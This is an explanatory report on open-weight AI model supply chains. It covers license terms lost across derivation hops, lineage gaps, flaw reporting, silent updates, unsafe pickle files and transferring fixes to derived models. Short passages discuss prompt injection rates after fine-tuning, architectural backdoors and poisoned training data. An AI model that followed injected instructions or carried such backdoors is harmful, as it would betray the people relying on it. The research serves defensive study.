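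Publishers of merged models can also replace a restriction with looser terms, as in the example. Xu and colleagues compared 2,289 merges whose parents had conflicting terms with 1,015 merges whose parents were all restrictive. Publishers gave permissive licenses to 6.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. The gap stayed between two and three percentage points after several statistical adjustments, but the matched groups still differed in age, so changing habits on the hub may explain part of the gap.

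### The seven-hop limit

An auditor can still reach a conclusion after a restriction has disappeared if the cards show clearly which terms apply at each step. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked whether the public evidence was enough to decide.

They called a model "missing" if it had neither a visible ethical restriction nor a recognized permissive license. They called it "ambiguous" if its own terms were visible but an ancestor's were missing, or if it was a merge with conflicting parents and too little evidence to settle the conflict. The auditable share is what remains:

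auditable share = 1 − missing share − ambiguous share.

In the example, D is missing because its license field is blank. If D's developer had copied C's Apache tag, the auditor would have had to examine the merge that produced C, which combined a parent under a restrictive license with one under a permissive license.

The auditable share drops from 100% to 38% after one hop, rises above 50% at some points between two and four hops, then falls to 26% at six hops and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first hop at which the share is 20% or less, which puts it at seven hops. It would also be seven hops with a threshold of 10%, and six with a threshold of 30%.

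The figures after the first hop more likely reflect which models people choose to build on than any improvement in documentation. A chain reaches the third hop only if somebody built on the model at the second, and people may prefer models with decent cards. The large drop at the first hop probably matters more in practice than the limit at seven hops, since most derived models are only one or two hops from a root. With a threshold of 40%, the limit would be one hop.

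The paper's definition of "missing" is also broad. It would apparently include a model with a noncommercial license and no ethical restrictions, even though that model's terms are visible. The auditable share may therefore be too low, but the broad definition cannot explain why the share falls so steeply after four hops.

A missing notice also doesn't cancel a legal term. Xu and colleagues state that their limit concerns what outsiders can establish from public evidence. If A's license binds the publisher of D, it does so even if D's card doesn't mention the license. The app's developer could be breaching a ban that nobody passed on.

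### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues argue that the loss is specific to how people reuse model weights. To test this, they examined packages on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python code. They started with packages under the GPL, which requires people who distribute derived software to keep it under the same terms, and followed the packages that depend on them. They scored each license from 0 (permissive) to 1 (the GPL and similar licenses).

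| Hops from the source | Models with a visible use restriction (fitted) | Average license score of Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 4% | 0.78 |

One column is the share of models with a certain kind of restriction, while the other is the average strictness of the licenses. The researchers also excluded Python packages without a recognizable license, but a missing license was one of the main things they counted among models. The last Python value comes from only 80 packages.

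Even taken at face value, the table shows similar drops for Python and models over the first hop or two. After that, the Python scores level off while the restrictions on models keep disappearing. This offers some support for the argument, but it does not show that Python's system would keep license terms visible if people used it for models.

Software probably preserves the record of license terms better than models do, partly because a Python installer fetches each required package separately, along with its license information. A package's author therefore does not have to repeat the terms of everything the package depends on. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, runs without any list of what went into it.

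### What a hub could do about it

Since the hub controls the cards, it could fill in some of the missing license terms or require publishers to do so. Xu and colleagues simulated three such policies on their graph. They applied each policy to different shares of the models with missing terms, from a quarter to all of them, and ran each version 500 times with a different random selection.

The first policy gives a model the strictest of its ancestors' terms. The second copies the ancestors' terms only if they all agree. Mandatory declaration requires definite terms for every model it reaches, and the hub treats a model as restricted if it has no ancestors to inherit from. The first two policies gave nearly identical results, so the table shows only one of them.

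| Share of models reached | Average limit, inheriting the strictest terms | Average limit, mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 hops | 7 hops |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance does little at first because one undocumented ancestor is enough to make a model ambiguous. Suppose the storytelling model had no license and no known parents. The hub could copy A's terms down to D, but it would have no terms to copy to the storytelling model, so C and D would stay ambiguous. Mandatory declaration removes this obstacle.

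The averages at 75% are not very informative because the limit under mandatory declaration ranged from 8 hops to more than 30, depending on which models the policy happened to reach. The paper's point estimate was only 9.

The simulation also counts any definite license terms as resolved, whether or not they are correct. A model that the hub marks as restricted by default counts, even if its author would have allowed any use. A real hub could ask the author, but many authors of old models would never answer, and others might pick a tag at random to get past the form. The simulation therefore shows how much of the graph a rule could fill in, but doesn't measure how reliable the result would be. Xu and colleagues conclude that declarations help most over the first few hops, and that deeper chains need records tied to the derivation itself, such as signed attestations.

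### Why the cards stay incomplete

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used models from the hub in projects on GitHub. Only 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers contacted replied, so the answers may not represent either group well.

Lack of time was the most common reason for an incomplete card. Nearly two thirds of the producers who answered the question said it often or always got in the way, and about 40% said the same of the technical difficulty of capturing all the details. Only around 10% often or always left a card incomplete because details of the base model were proprietary. Just 22% of producers said they fully documented more than four fifths of their models.

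About 28% of producers and 31% of consumers had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. The main obstacles were as follows.

| Obstacle to tracing a model's lineage | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping changes that are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
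| No clear link from a derived model to its parent | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |

To check which base a model came from, 60% of producers and 40% of consumers relied on the hub's own tags and cards. Only 24% of producers and 15% of consumers inspected the model directly. Most people who verify a model's parent therefore rely on the same record they complain is incomplete.

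Ajibode and colleagues also report that producers and consumers look for information in different places. For example, 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README, while 38% of consumers expect them in the model card. But on Hugging Face the README is the model card, so part of this disagreement may be about what to call it. Training settings are stronger evidence of a mismatch, since 68% of producers put them in the README, while 42% of consumers look for them in configuration files.

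Demand for a better record is also weaker than the complaints suggest. Only 16% of producers and 6% of consumers chose hidden upstream dependencies as one of their three main worries about reusing a model. Consumers worried far more that a model would not perform as advertised. They favored a mandatory card template and a rule that publishers disclose dependencies, but producers, who would have to do the work, preferred clearer names and version numbers. Both groups expected resistance to formal bills of materials.

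### Influence that copies no weights

Even a complete base model field would leave out some of the models that shaped B. Suppose B's developer had used T, another company's model, to write thousands of medical questions and answers, and then fine-tuned A on them. B would contain none of T's weights, but it might have picked up T's mistakes, tone and tendency to refuse certain questions. The base model field would correctly name A, but people reading it wouldn't know to check for warnings about T.

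Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a "hidden heritage problem" in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They argue that users cannot tell whether a model's safety behavior comes from its own developer or from another system whose outputs were used in training. They propose a card on which publishers would list the base model's exact version, any model that generated training data or judged answers, and the approximate share of the data that came from such models. Publishers could also tick "unknown".

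The argument is reasonable, but the paper does not measure how often publishers leave this influence out. Its data come from a keyword search of the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Almost all the models had a card, 85% had an explicit license and 21% had a policy on acceptable use. The reported figure for safety-specific content, 75%, is probably too high. "Capabilities" was a keyword for both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so an ordinary sentence about a model's capabilities would have counted as safety content. Models with more downloads did not have more safety keywords in their cards, which suggests that popularity alone will not produce better cards.

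*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces this kind of influence with ModSleuth, a system based on the AI agent Claude Code. ModSleuth reads a model's official papers, cards and code, and records every other model or dataset that contributed to it, with a supporting passage for each link. It then repeats the search for each model or dataset it has found. The researchers first tried to do this by hand, but after many hours on a single model, they still did not have a reasonably complete graph of these links.

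Unclear names cause much of the difficulty. A paper might refer to "Olmo 3 32B" when several models fit that name, while the code calls a dataset by an internal name that appears nowhere else. ModSleuth doesn't tie such a reference to a particular version until it finds evidence for that version.

The researchers applied ModSleuth to four releases with unusually thorough documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 links that a second AI model could confirm from the sources. The best of four general-purpose AI systems found 314 when given the task in a single prompt. Adding relevant links from separate investigations of upstream models brought ModSleuth's total to 1,654.

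| How the upstream model or dataset contributed | Confirmed links |
|---|---|
| As training data | 813 |
| By generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data | 350 |
| As a source of weights | 28 |
| In evaluations and comparisons that guided development | 360 |
| As a source of methods | 103 |

Only 28 of the links, or 1.7%, are of the kind that the base model field can record. The table doesn't measure how much each link matters. A base model may determine most of what a derived model can do, while a filter that removed a few web pages may have had no noticeable effect. But the table shows how much of a model's history the hub's lineage graph leaves out, even when the developers have published it somewhere. Between 75% and 82% of each release's links led to another organization.

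For example, the main paper for DR Tulu, a model for research questions, describes training data generated by OpenAI models. An appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Connecting DR Tulu to Claude requires reading three documents and assuming that nobody changed the default.

SmolLM3's indirect link to Llama 3 may have legal consequences. Its card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as training data. A classifier trained on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's ratings of educational value selected those pages. The Llama 3 license forbids using the model's output to improve language models outside the Llama family. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether ratings used to train a filter count as such output. A developer who reads only SmolLM3's card would not know that this restriction might apply.

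Hidden links can also make test results harder to interpret. Nemotron 3 Super's training included data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and Nvidia then reported the model's score on the same benchmark. For another model, Nvidia removed examples from every code repository in that benchmark. Neither score sheet includes this difference, which anyone comparing the two scores would need to know.

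ModSleuth can only find what developers have written down, so it misses any synthetic dataset that its creator never mentioned, and its counts are minimums. A model with few links may have had few influences, or its developer may have disclosed little. Most models on the hub have far less documentation than these four.

Developers can act on this information when it exists. For Olmo 3, Ai2 wanted to use a large collection of reasoning examples that several models had generated. It kept only the DeepSeek and Qwen examples that involved no Llama model, which it could do only because someone had already recorded which model produced each example. For three other datasets, Ai2 followed published recipes but regenerated the data with Qwen models, which have more permissive terms.

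## How warnings and fixes travel between upstream and downstream developers

Developer A has trained the flaw out of its model and published version 2. The app's users benefit only if the news reaches people developer A may never have heard of. Software developers face the same problem when someone finds a security hole in a popular package. They have built a reasonably good system for handling it, but most of its parts have no working counterpart for models.

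### How a software fix reaches its users

Suppose an app uses version 2.3.1 of a package called textparse. The app has a dependency list, a file naming the packages it needs. Many projects also have a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages need. When researchers find a security hole in textparse, its maintainers release version 2.3.2 and publish an advisory in a public database. The advisory lists the affected versions, here everything before 2.3.2, in a form that programs can read.

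Tools such as npm audit, pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot then compare each project's packages with the advisories and warn its developer about any match. The app's developer can therefore get a warning about textparse without following news about it, even if the maintainers of textparse do not know that the app exists.

Developers can ignore alerts, and Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, point out that risks in the npm and Maven package collections also spread through indirect dependencies that are hard for downstream developers to see. But a developer who wants to keep up with fixes can do so.

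| What the system needs | Software packages | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A list of components | Dependency list and lockfile, including indirect dependencies | An optional base model field that names the parent |
| A version number | Part of every release, with a hash in the lockfile | Often none, though the page's history records each upload |
| A public advisory | A database entry with the affected versions | Scanner warnings for some models, mainly about unsafe files |
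| An automatic alert | npm audit, pip-audit, Dependabot | No mature counterpart |

Hugging Face recommends that developers request a model at a particular commit, a saved state of the page's files that has its own hash. Nguyen and colleagues mention this, but they also write that no mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash, which is a slight overstatement. Requesting a particular commit is optional, and it protects only against unexpected changes. An app that always requests the same commit will keep loading the flawed version after a fix comes out. In software, an alert prompts developers to move to the new version, but developers who always request a model at the same commit get no such alert.

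### Following A's fix through the chain

The fix requires five steps. Someone reports the flaw to developer A, who corrects it and announces the correction. A person or a program then matches the announcement to models B, C and D, and the developers of those models notice the match.

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the news would fail to reach a given downstream developer about two times in three. Nobody has measured these rates, and the steps probably aren't independent. A company that handles reports carefully may also write clear announcements, which would make the chance of all five succeeding higher than this calculation gives.

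Matching is probably the weakest step. At the rate Chen and colleagues found among popular models, all three links from D to A would be on record only about a third of the time. With matching at that level and the other four steps still at 80%, the overall chance would fall from 33% to about 13%. Even if developer A always announced its fixes, the overall chance would rise only from 33% to 41% with the other four steps at 80%.

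### Getting a report to the right developer

The flaw might first show up in the app. Suppose a security researcher notices that D's safety training fails when a prompt has an odd format. The researcher has no particular reason to suspect A and may not know where to report the problem.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security organizations and AI incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories of harm, so filling in one did not make the next much quicker. The AI developers' forms accepted only reports about the developers' own systems.

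Eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organizations in some way, but researchers often had to complete several overlapping forms to reach everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one company may therefore leave the others uninformed.

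The team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to many recipients. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions, and the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are mandatory. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report. It suggests recipients based on the model the researcher names, but the researcher decides who gets the report. Hugging Face, several AI developers and the vulnerability coordinators CERT and MITRE helped design the tool.

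This would save the researcher a lot of work if the same flaw affected several well-known models. It helps less with D, because the researcher would name D as the affected system and the tool cannot trace D back to A. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, and they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

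Developer A also needs a channel that outsiders can find. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 one-point indicators. Seven of these concern monitoring after release, including whether a company explains how outsiders can report flaws, runs a public bug bounty and states its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. They also cover incident reporting, user feedback and work with governments. On average, the companies earned 43% of the points for these seven indicators. Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight flagship model.

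| Company and flagship model | Monitoring points, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |

Alibaba therefore got no point for explaining how to report a flaw, although people have built well over 100,000 models on its Qwen family. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that scores zero may still act on reports. Anthropic, for instance, has a bug bounty program but missed the point for it because it had left out key terms. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit their own information, so Wan and colleagues searched public sources with the help of a Chinese speaker. They may have missed something, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have similar trouble finding it.

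### Finding out that a new version exists

All 13 companies in the index publish a change log for their flagship model. Six of them, including Meta and DeepSeek, do not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues note that without one, downstream developers may find it hard to understand what has changed or to make sure they are using the right version.

These are large companies, and most publishers on the hub are much smaller. Chen and colleagues tracked weekly changes across the whole hub. Their methods section gives the observation period as 13 weeks, from 1 March to 1 June 2025, but their results come from 17 weekly snapshots taken between 12 March and 2 July. The team took its snapshots on Wednesdays, and the longer period contains exactly 17 of them, so it is almost certainly the right one.

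In an average week, publishers added 27,311 models, more than four times as many as they deleted, and 7,432 of the new models had a declared parent. So if even a few weeks pass between the discovery of a flaw in a popular base model and its announcement, people can build many more models on that base.

Publishers also changed 145,445 existing models, or 8.0% of the total. Chen and colleagues counted a model as updated if somebody changed more than its documentation after the first upload and described the change with a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". This test is loose, since uploading the latest stage of an unfinished training run would count the same as correcting a safety flaw.

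The updates were much more common among base models, the ones others had built on. By the paper's counts, 13,666 of the 49,648 base models on the hub changed, or more than a quarter, compared with about 7% of derived models. Changes are therefore most common in the models where they matter to the most people downstream.

Few publishers announce updates in a form that programs can use. The model card has a field for linking to a newer version, but only 1,899 models used it, which is 0.1% of all models and at most 1.3% of the updated ones. The comparison with updated models is a little unfair, because a publisher who replaces the files on the same page may see no reason to link to another. Those updates appear in the page's history, where people can find them if they look.

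But B's developer has little reason to check A's page, since B works the same whatever happens there. Chen and colleagues say such a developer faces the question "does a newer version even exist, and how would I know?"

### Models that already have a public warning

Unsafe model files can show what happens when a warning exists. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data. Loading a pickle file can run those commands on the user's computer. The newer Safetensors format stores only data. Scanners can search files for suspicious commands, which is much easier than checking whether a model will misbehave on some unknown prompt.

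Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 in a database linked to Hugging Face. The database covers unsafe pickle files, backdoors built into a model's architecture, and unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model. The researchers then searched for these models' names in public code on GitHub, in software packages, in the base model fields of other models, and in Spaces, the apps that Hugging Face hosts.

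| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Base model fields | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The counts show that flagged models are in wide use, but not that developers ignored the warnings. The study covers one point in time and does not compare use before and after each flag. Some of the code may be older than the warning or long abandoned. The most frequently mentioned model, in 350 repositories, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A flag does not mean that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

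The counts are too low in other respects. The search could not cover private code and missed programs that take a model's name from a separate settings file. The 419 children include only models whose publishers filled in the base model field. Of these, 43 had their own flag, but the scanner may not have checked all the others.

One flagged model, the text sentiment classifier distilbert-student, has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 GitHub repositories. One of these belongs to activepieces, a task automation tool that publishes ready-to-run packages containing the reference. Of the 24 models that declare distilbert-student as their parent, only four have moved to Safetensors, and the other 20 still use the older format. This is a fairly clear case of a safer format failing to spread, even though switching requires no retraining.

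The evidence that the original danger spread is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the child models may have inherited the vulnerability, and several triggered scanner warnings. But a developer who fine-tunes a model normally saves the result as a new file, which would not usually include commands hidden in the old one. Most of the child models had not been scanned, so whether the danger spread remains unknown.

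### Whether developers check what they load

The researchers also examined how programs use the flagged models. They took 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories and replaced each flagged model's name with a marker. They then converted the code into graphs that show how the marker moves through the program, and used an algorithm to find the most common patterns.

In the most common patterns, the program passes the model's name straight to a loading function or stores it briefly first. Some programs include a condition, but only to choose which model to load or whether to download it again. None of these patterns checks the model's hash, origin or contents.

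The algorithm returned only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could easily have missed a check that a few careful developers wrote. The result is evidence that such checks are rare, but it can't show that nobody makes them.

For five major frameworks, Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the specific flaw. In 553 of them, the program lacked the relevant protection or had turned it off. Whether an attacker could exploit any one of them depends on the file and on how the program runs.

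Almost all of these cases, 533, involved pickle or similar formats. In 272 of them, the developer used a loading function that the researchers describe as having no safeguard against such files. In the other 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or disabled it. Using the available safeguards would therefore have fixed only about half of the cases.

Many frameworks rely on the same few download and loading functions, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest strengthening these functions to protect many programs at once. A loading function could also check a model's hash against a list of models with known flaws and warn the developer of a match, much as audit tools do for packages. That would work for exact copies of A, but B, C and D have different hashes. To warn their users about A's flaw, the function would also need a record of where those models came from.

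### When developers pass the message on themselves

Without automatic matching, the news might pass from A's developer to B's, then to C's, then to D's. Hopkins and colleagues studied how information degrades in a chain like this, although their participants passed along an explanation of a model's decision rather than a notice about a fix.

In a hypothetical example, several companies have built a hiring tool together. One company's model extracts text from a résumé, another rates the candidate, and a third recommends whether to hire. To explain a rejection to a candidate who asks why, the last company has to combine an explanation of its own model with the explanations its suppliers provide, because it cannot examine their models directly.

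An explanation here is a set of slopes, which estimate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The company combines them using the chain rule from calculus, multiplying the slopes along the chain of models. Suppose each of three models doubles its input, so the true combined slope is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If every company estimates its own slope 10% too high, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2 ≈ 10.6, about a third too high.

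Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version of this for random errors. In a chain of d models, under certain assumptions about smoothness and independence, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)).

Here e is the expected squared error of the explanation at the start of the chain, while C and K depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C is 2, every additional model doubles the contribution of the original error. If C is less than 1, that contribution shrinks with each model, so a long chain is not always a serious problem. The researchers show that the bound is tight, meaning the error can reach it.

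They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. Each model received the outputs of one or more suppliers, which could have suppliers of their own. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanation for 100 inputs with one computed by someone who could query the whole system. The two explanations became less similar as the chain grew longer and as each model had more suppliers. Candidates who followed the combined explanation would generally have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

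Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people should be careful about passing any kind of information along an AI supply chain. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Developer A's announcement is text that B's developer can forward unchanged. In addition, the models in the simulation pass their outputs to one another, whereas B, C and D are successive modifications of a single set of weights.

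The result is more relevant if each developer adds their own judgment. B's developer might run a few tests and report that the flaw seems mostly gone. C's developer might trust that report, test the merged model on a few other prompts, and tell D's developer there is nothing to worry about. Each step adds some error, and D's developer can't tell how much. Forwarding the original announcement with the test results would avoid much of this.

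### Hosted models and unannounced changes

An app's developer can send prompts to a model on another company's servers instead of downloading one. The company can then replace the model for all its customers at once, so a fix can reach the app without its developer doing anything. But other changes can arrive the same way. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break a product built on the earlier version, and that the product's developer may be unable to reverse the effect.

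*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well companies disclose such changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behavior without a public notice tying it to a named version and a date. The change can be to the weights, a safety filter, or the company's standing instructions to the model. The paper scores nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts, which mostly run other companies' models.

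| What companies with their own models provide | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Release notes or a change log | 8 |
| Notes on changes in the behavior of particular versions | 3 or 4 |
| Labels for changes that affect safety | 2 |
| A public list of the exact version behind each general model name | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model in service is the one in the safety evaluation | 0 |

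The paper gives two different counts for the notes on behavior, three and four. With either count, companies announce new models far more consistently than they describe changes to existing ones.

A familiar name may also refer to a series of different models. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its public release notes list ten releases under that name over 19 months. But a developer who did not follow the notes could not tell from the name which model had produced a given answer.

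A single rater assigned the scores, and a co-author then audited the rater's evidence. The scores measure what companies disclose, not how often companies make changes without telling anyone. Customers could look for such changes by running the same tests regularly, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or could plausibly restrict benchmarking.

Hosts add another layer between the original developer and the app. A host might save money by running an open-weight model at lower precision, which can change the model's behavior. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose each model's precision. It ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq offered the same model without stating the precision. If OpenAI published a fix that depended on the precision, Groq's customers would not know whether it applied to them.

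Another host, Replicate, identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps earlier versions available. A customer who has tested one version can later confirm that Replicate is still running it. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as evidence that other companies could technically offer the same.

Old versions can also stay in service after their developer has withdrawn them. Cohere retired a version of its Command R model from its own service on 15 September 2025, but Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, offered it until 19 August 2026, about 11 months longer. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice reconciling the two dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock's end date was 10 September.

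Neither company is known to have retired its model because of a flaw, and the extra months may have helped customers who needed time to switch. But the same delay could occur with a flawed model. A customer who read only Cohere's retirement notice might have assumed the old version was gone.

For some Llama models, Groq automatically sends requests for an old version to a newer one. Customers get the newer model without changing their code, whether or not they have tested their product with it. Developer A cannot do the same for D, which is already on people's phones as part of the app.

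## What it takes to apply an upstream fix to a derived model

Even if the developers of B, C and D hear about developer A's fix, they still have to find out whether their own models have the flaw. If so, they have to apply the correction to weights that fine-tuning, merging and rounding have changed since A published them.

### What a derived model inherits

Chen and colleagues measured how three risks changed from parent to child in 105 pairs of models. The child was a fine-tune in 75 pairs, a merge in 18 and a quantization in 12. They tested how often each model made unfaithful statements about news articles (10,000 passages), complied with harmful requests (520 cases), and followed instructions that an attacker had inserted into its input, known as prompt injection (4,900 cases).

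The table gives the median change from parent to child in percentage points, with the range in parentheses where the paper reports one. The ranges appear to leave out some outliers.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Pairs | Unfaithful statements | Harmful requests | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | −6 (−21 to +7) | −3 (−15 to +36) | +22 (+16 to +36) |
| Adapter or similar | 16 | 0 (−1 to 0) | −4 (−9 to +1) | 0 (−8 to +3) |
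| Other or unclear | 40 | 0 | −2 | +11 |

Adapters changed little, so a model with an adapter probably keeps most of its base model's weaknesses. Full fine-tuning made models easier to hijack through prompt injection. The paper also concludes that full fine-tuning often increases compliance with harmful requests, but median compliance fell slightly, and only some models got much worse.

The researchers tested four models quantized to eight, four and two bits. The eight-bit and four-bit versions mostly behaved like the originals. At two bits, unfaithful statements generally increased, while harmful compliance and prompt injection often dropped suddenly, especially in two small models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights. The paper's introduction reports the opposite for harmful compliance, but the detailed results don't support it. These drops may reflect a badly damaged model's failure to follow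 any instructions rather than an improvement in safety.

Merged models rarely scored near the average of their parents. On a given test, they tended to resemble either the safest or the riskiest parent, and which one varied from merge to merge, so C's developer can't predict C's behavior by testing only B. D, at four bits, probably behaves much like C.

Chen and colleagues also tested six longer chains and found that the same patterns mostly held. But these are overall rates, which are of little use for judging one particular flaw. D could refuse harmful requests more often than A on average and still fail every time somebody uses the odd prompt format.

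### Three kinds of fix

How much work the fix takes depends on what developer A changed.

The easiest fixes don't change the weights. If the flaw is in A's prompt template, the text pattern that marks where a user's message begins and ends, developer A could correct a few lines. Other developers who use the same template could copy the correction, though D's developer might also have to rebuild a GGUF file, since those usually contain the template. But 34% of the popular language models that Chen and colleagues checked by hand had no template on record, so people downstream may not know which one to correct. If the flaw is in the code that loads the model, the app's developer can update that software. If the flaw is an unsafe file format, each developer can save the same weights in a safer one.

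A flaw in behavior usually requires new weights, in B, C and D as well as in A.

The third kind of fix removes something from the training data, such as poisoned examples or private records. Developer A then has to retrain its model, so everyone downstream faces the same work as for any other change to the weights. They also have to check their own data, because if the medical texts contain the same bad examples, fine-tuning A's corrected model on them could bring the flaw back.

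| What developer A changed | B (fine-tune) | C (merge) | D (quantized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, file format or loading code | Copy the change | Copy the change | Copy the change and possibly rebuild the file |
| Behavior held in the weights | Move the fine-tuning to the new A | Merge again with the new B | Quantize the new C |
| Training data | As above, after checking the medical texts | As above, after checking the storytelling model | Quantize the new C |

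For the last row, C's developer needs to know what went into the storytelling model, which its card may not list.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

The most direct way to update B is to run the same fine-tuning on version 2 of A. This requires the medical texts, the training settings and someone willing to do the work. B's developer may have deleted the data or lost interest in the model. C's developer has to wait for the new B before repeating the merge, and D's developer has to wait for the new C.

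Repeating the fine-tuning can also weaken the fix. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this with knowledge edits, which are small changes to a model's weights that replace particular facts. They edited several models, fine-tuned them on unrelated questions and checked whether the edits still worked, covering 254 configurations. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the edits by an average of 38%, and two kinds of adapter reduced it by 29% to 30%.

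The averages suggest that adapters are gentler, but this depends heavily on the model.

| Edited model | Average loss after full fine-tuning | Average loss after adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5% | 19% to 24% |
| GPT-2 XL | 35% | 42% to 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 20% to 26% |

Full fine-tuning did less damage than adapter training in two of the three models. Its average damage was higher only because of Llama 2. In one Llama 2 test with 1,000 edits, the success rate fell from 93% to 24% after full fine-tuning and to about 50% after adapter training.

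A safety fix might last longer than these edits if developer A trained it into the model with varied examples. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts fade more than facts a model learned in its original training. It suggests this is because an edit changes only certain layers or relies on a single wording, while ordinary training presents a fact in many forms. But neither study tested safety fixes.

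The two studies also conflict on how to protect an edit. The retention study found that freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning helps. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the other layers erased more edits than training every layer. B's developer therefore has no reliable way to preserve the fix and needs to test for the flaw again after fine-tuning.

### Carrying over the difference

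B's developer may be able to avoid retraining by reusing the change that fine-tuning made to A's weights. For every weight,

new derived = new base + (old derived − old base).

Suppose one weight was 1.00 in the old A and 1.20 in the old B, so fine-tuning had added 0.20. In version 2, developer A lowered the weight to 0.70. The new B gets

0.70 + (1.20 − 1.00) = 0.90.

The fix lowered A's weight by 0.30, but the weight in the new B is only 0.10 lower than in the old A, because the fine-tuning cancelled two thirds of the correction to that weight. B's own weight still fell by the full 0.30, from 1.20 to 0.90, which may be enough to remove the flaw. The developer cannot tell from the arithmetic alone and has to test the new B for both the flaw and its medical ability.

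The same arithmetic works for the merge. With λ as B's share of C, redoing the merge with the new B gives

new C = old C + λ × (new A − old A).

C's developer can therefore apply the fix without waiting for B's developer. But if λ is 0.5, the weight in C falls by only 0.15, so C gets half the correction. If the storytelling model also came from A, it would need correcting too.

D's developer could do the same calculation with C's 16-bit weights, both versions of A and the value of λ, and then quantize the result, but rounding can erase part of the fix. With a scale of 0.02, D stores a weight of 0.0731 as 4, and still stores it as 4 if the fix lowers it to 0.0711. A weight closer to a rounding boundary might instead change by a full step of 0.02.

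### When the difference transfers

In March 2025, *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues) tested the formula on real releases. Meta publishes each version of Llama as a base model and as an "Instruct" model, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers subtracted the Llama 3.0 base weights from the Llama 3.0 Instruct weights and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base. All of these models have 8 billion weights, and the scores are percentages.

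| Model | Grade-school math | Competition math | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
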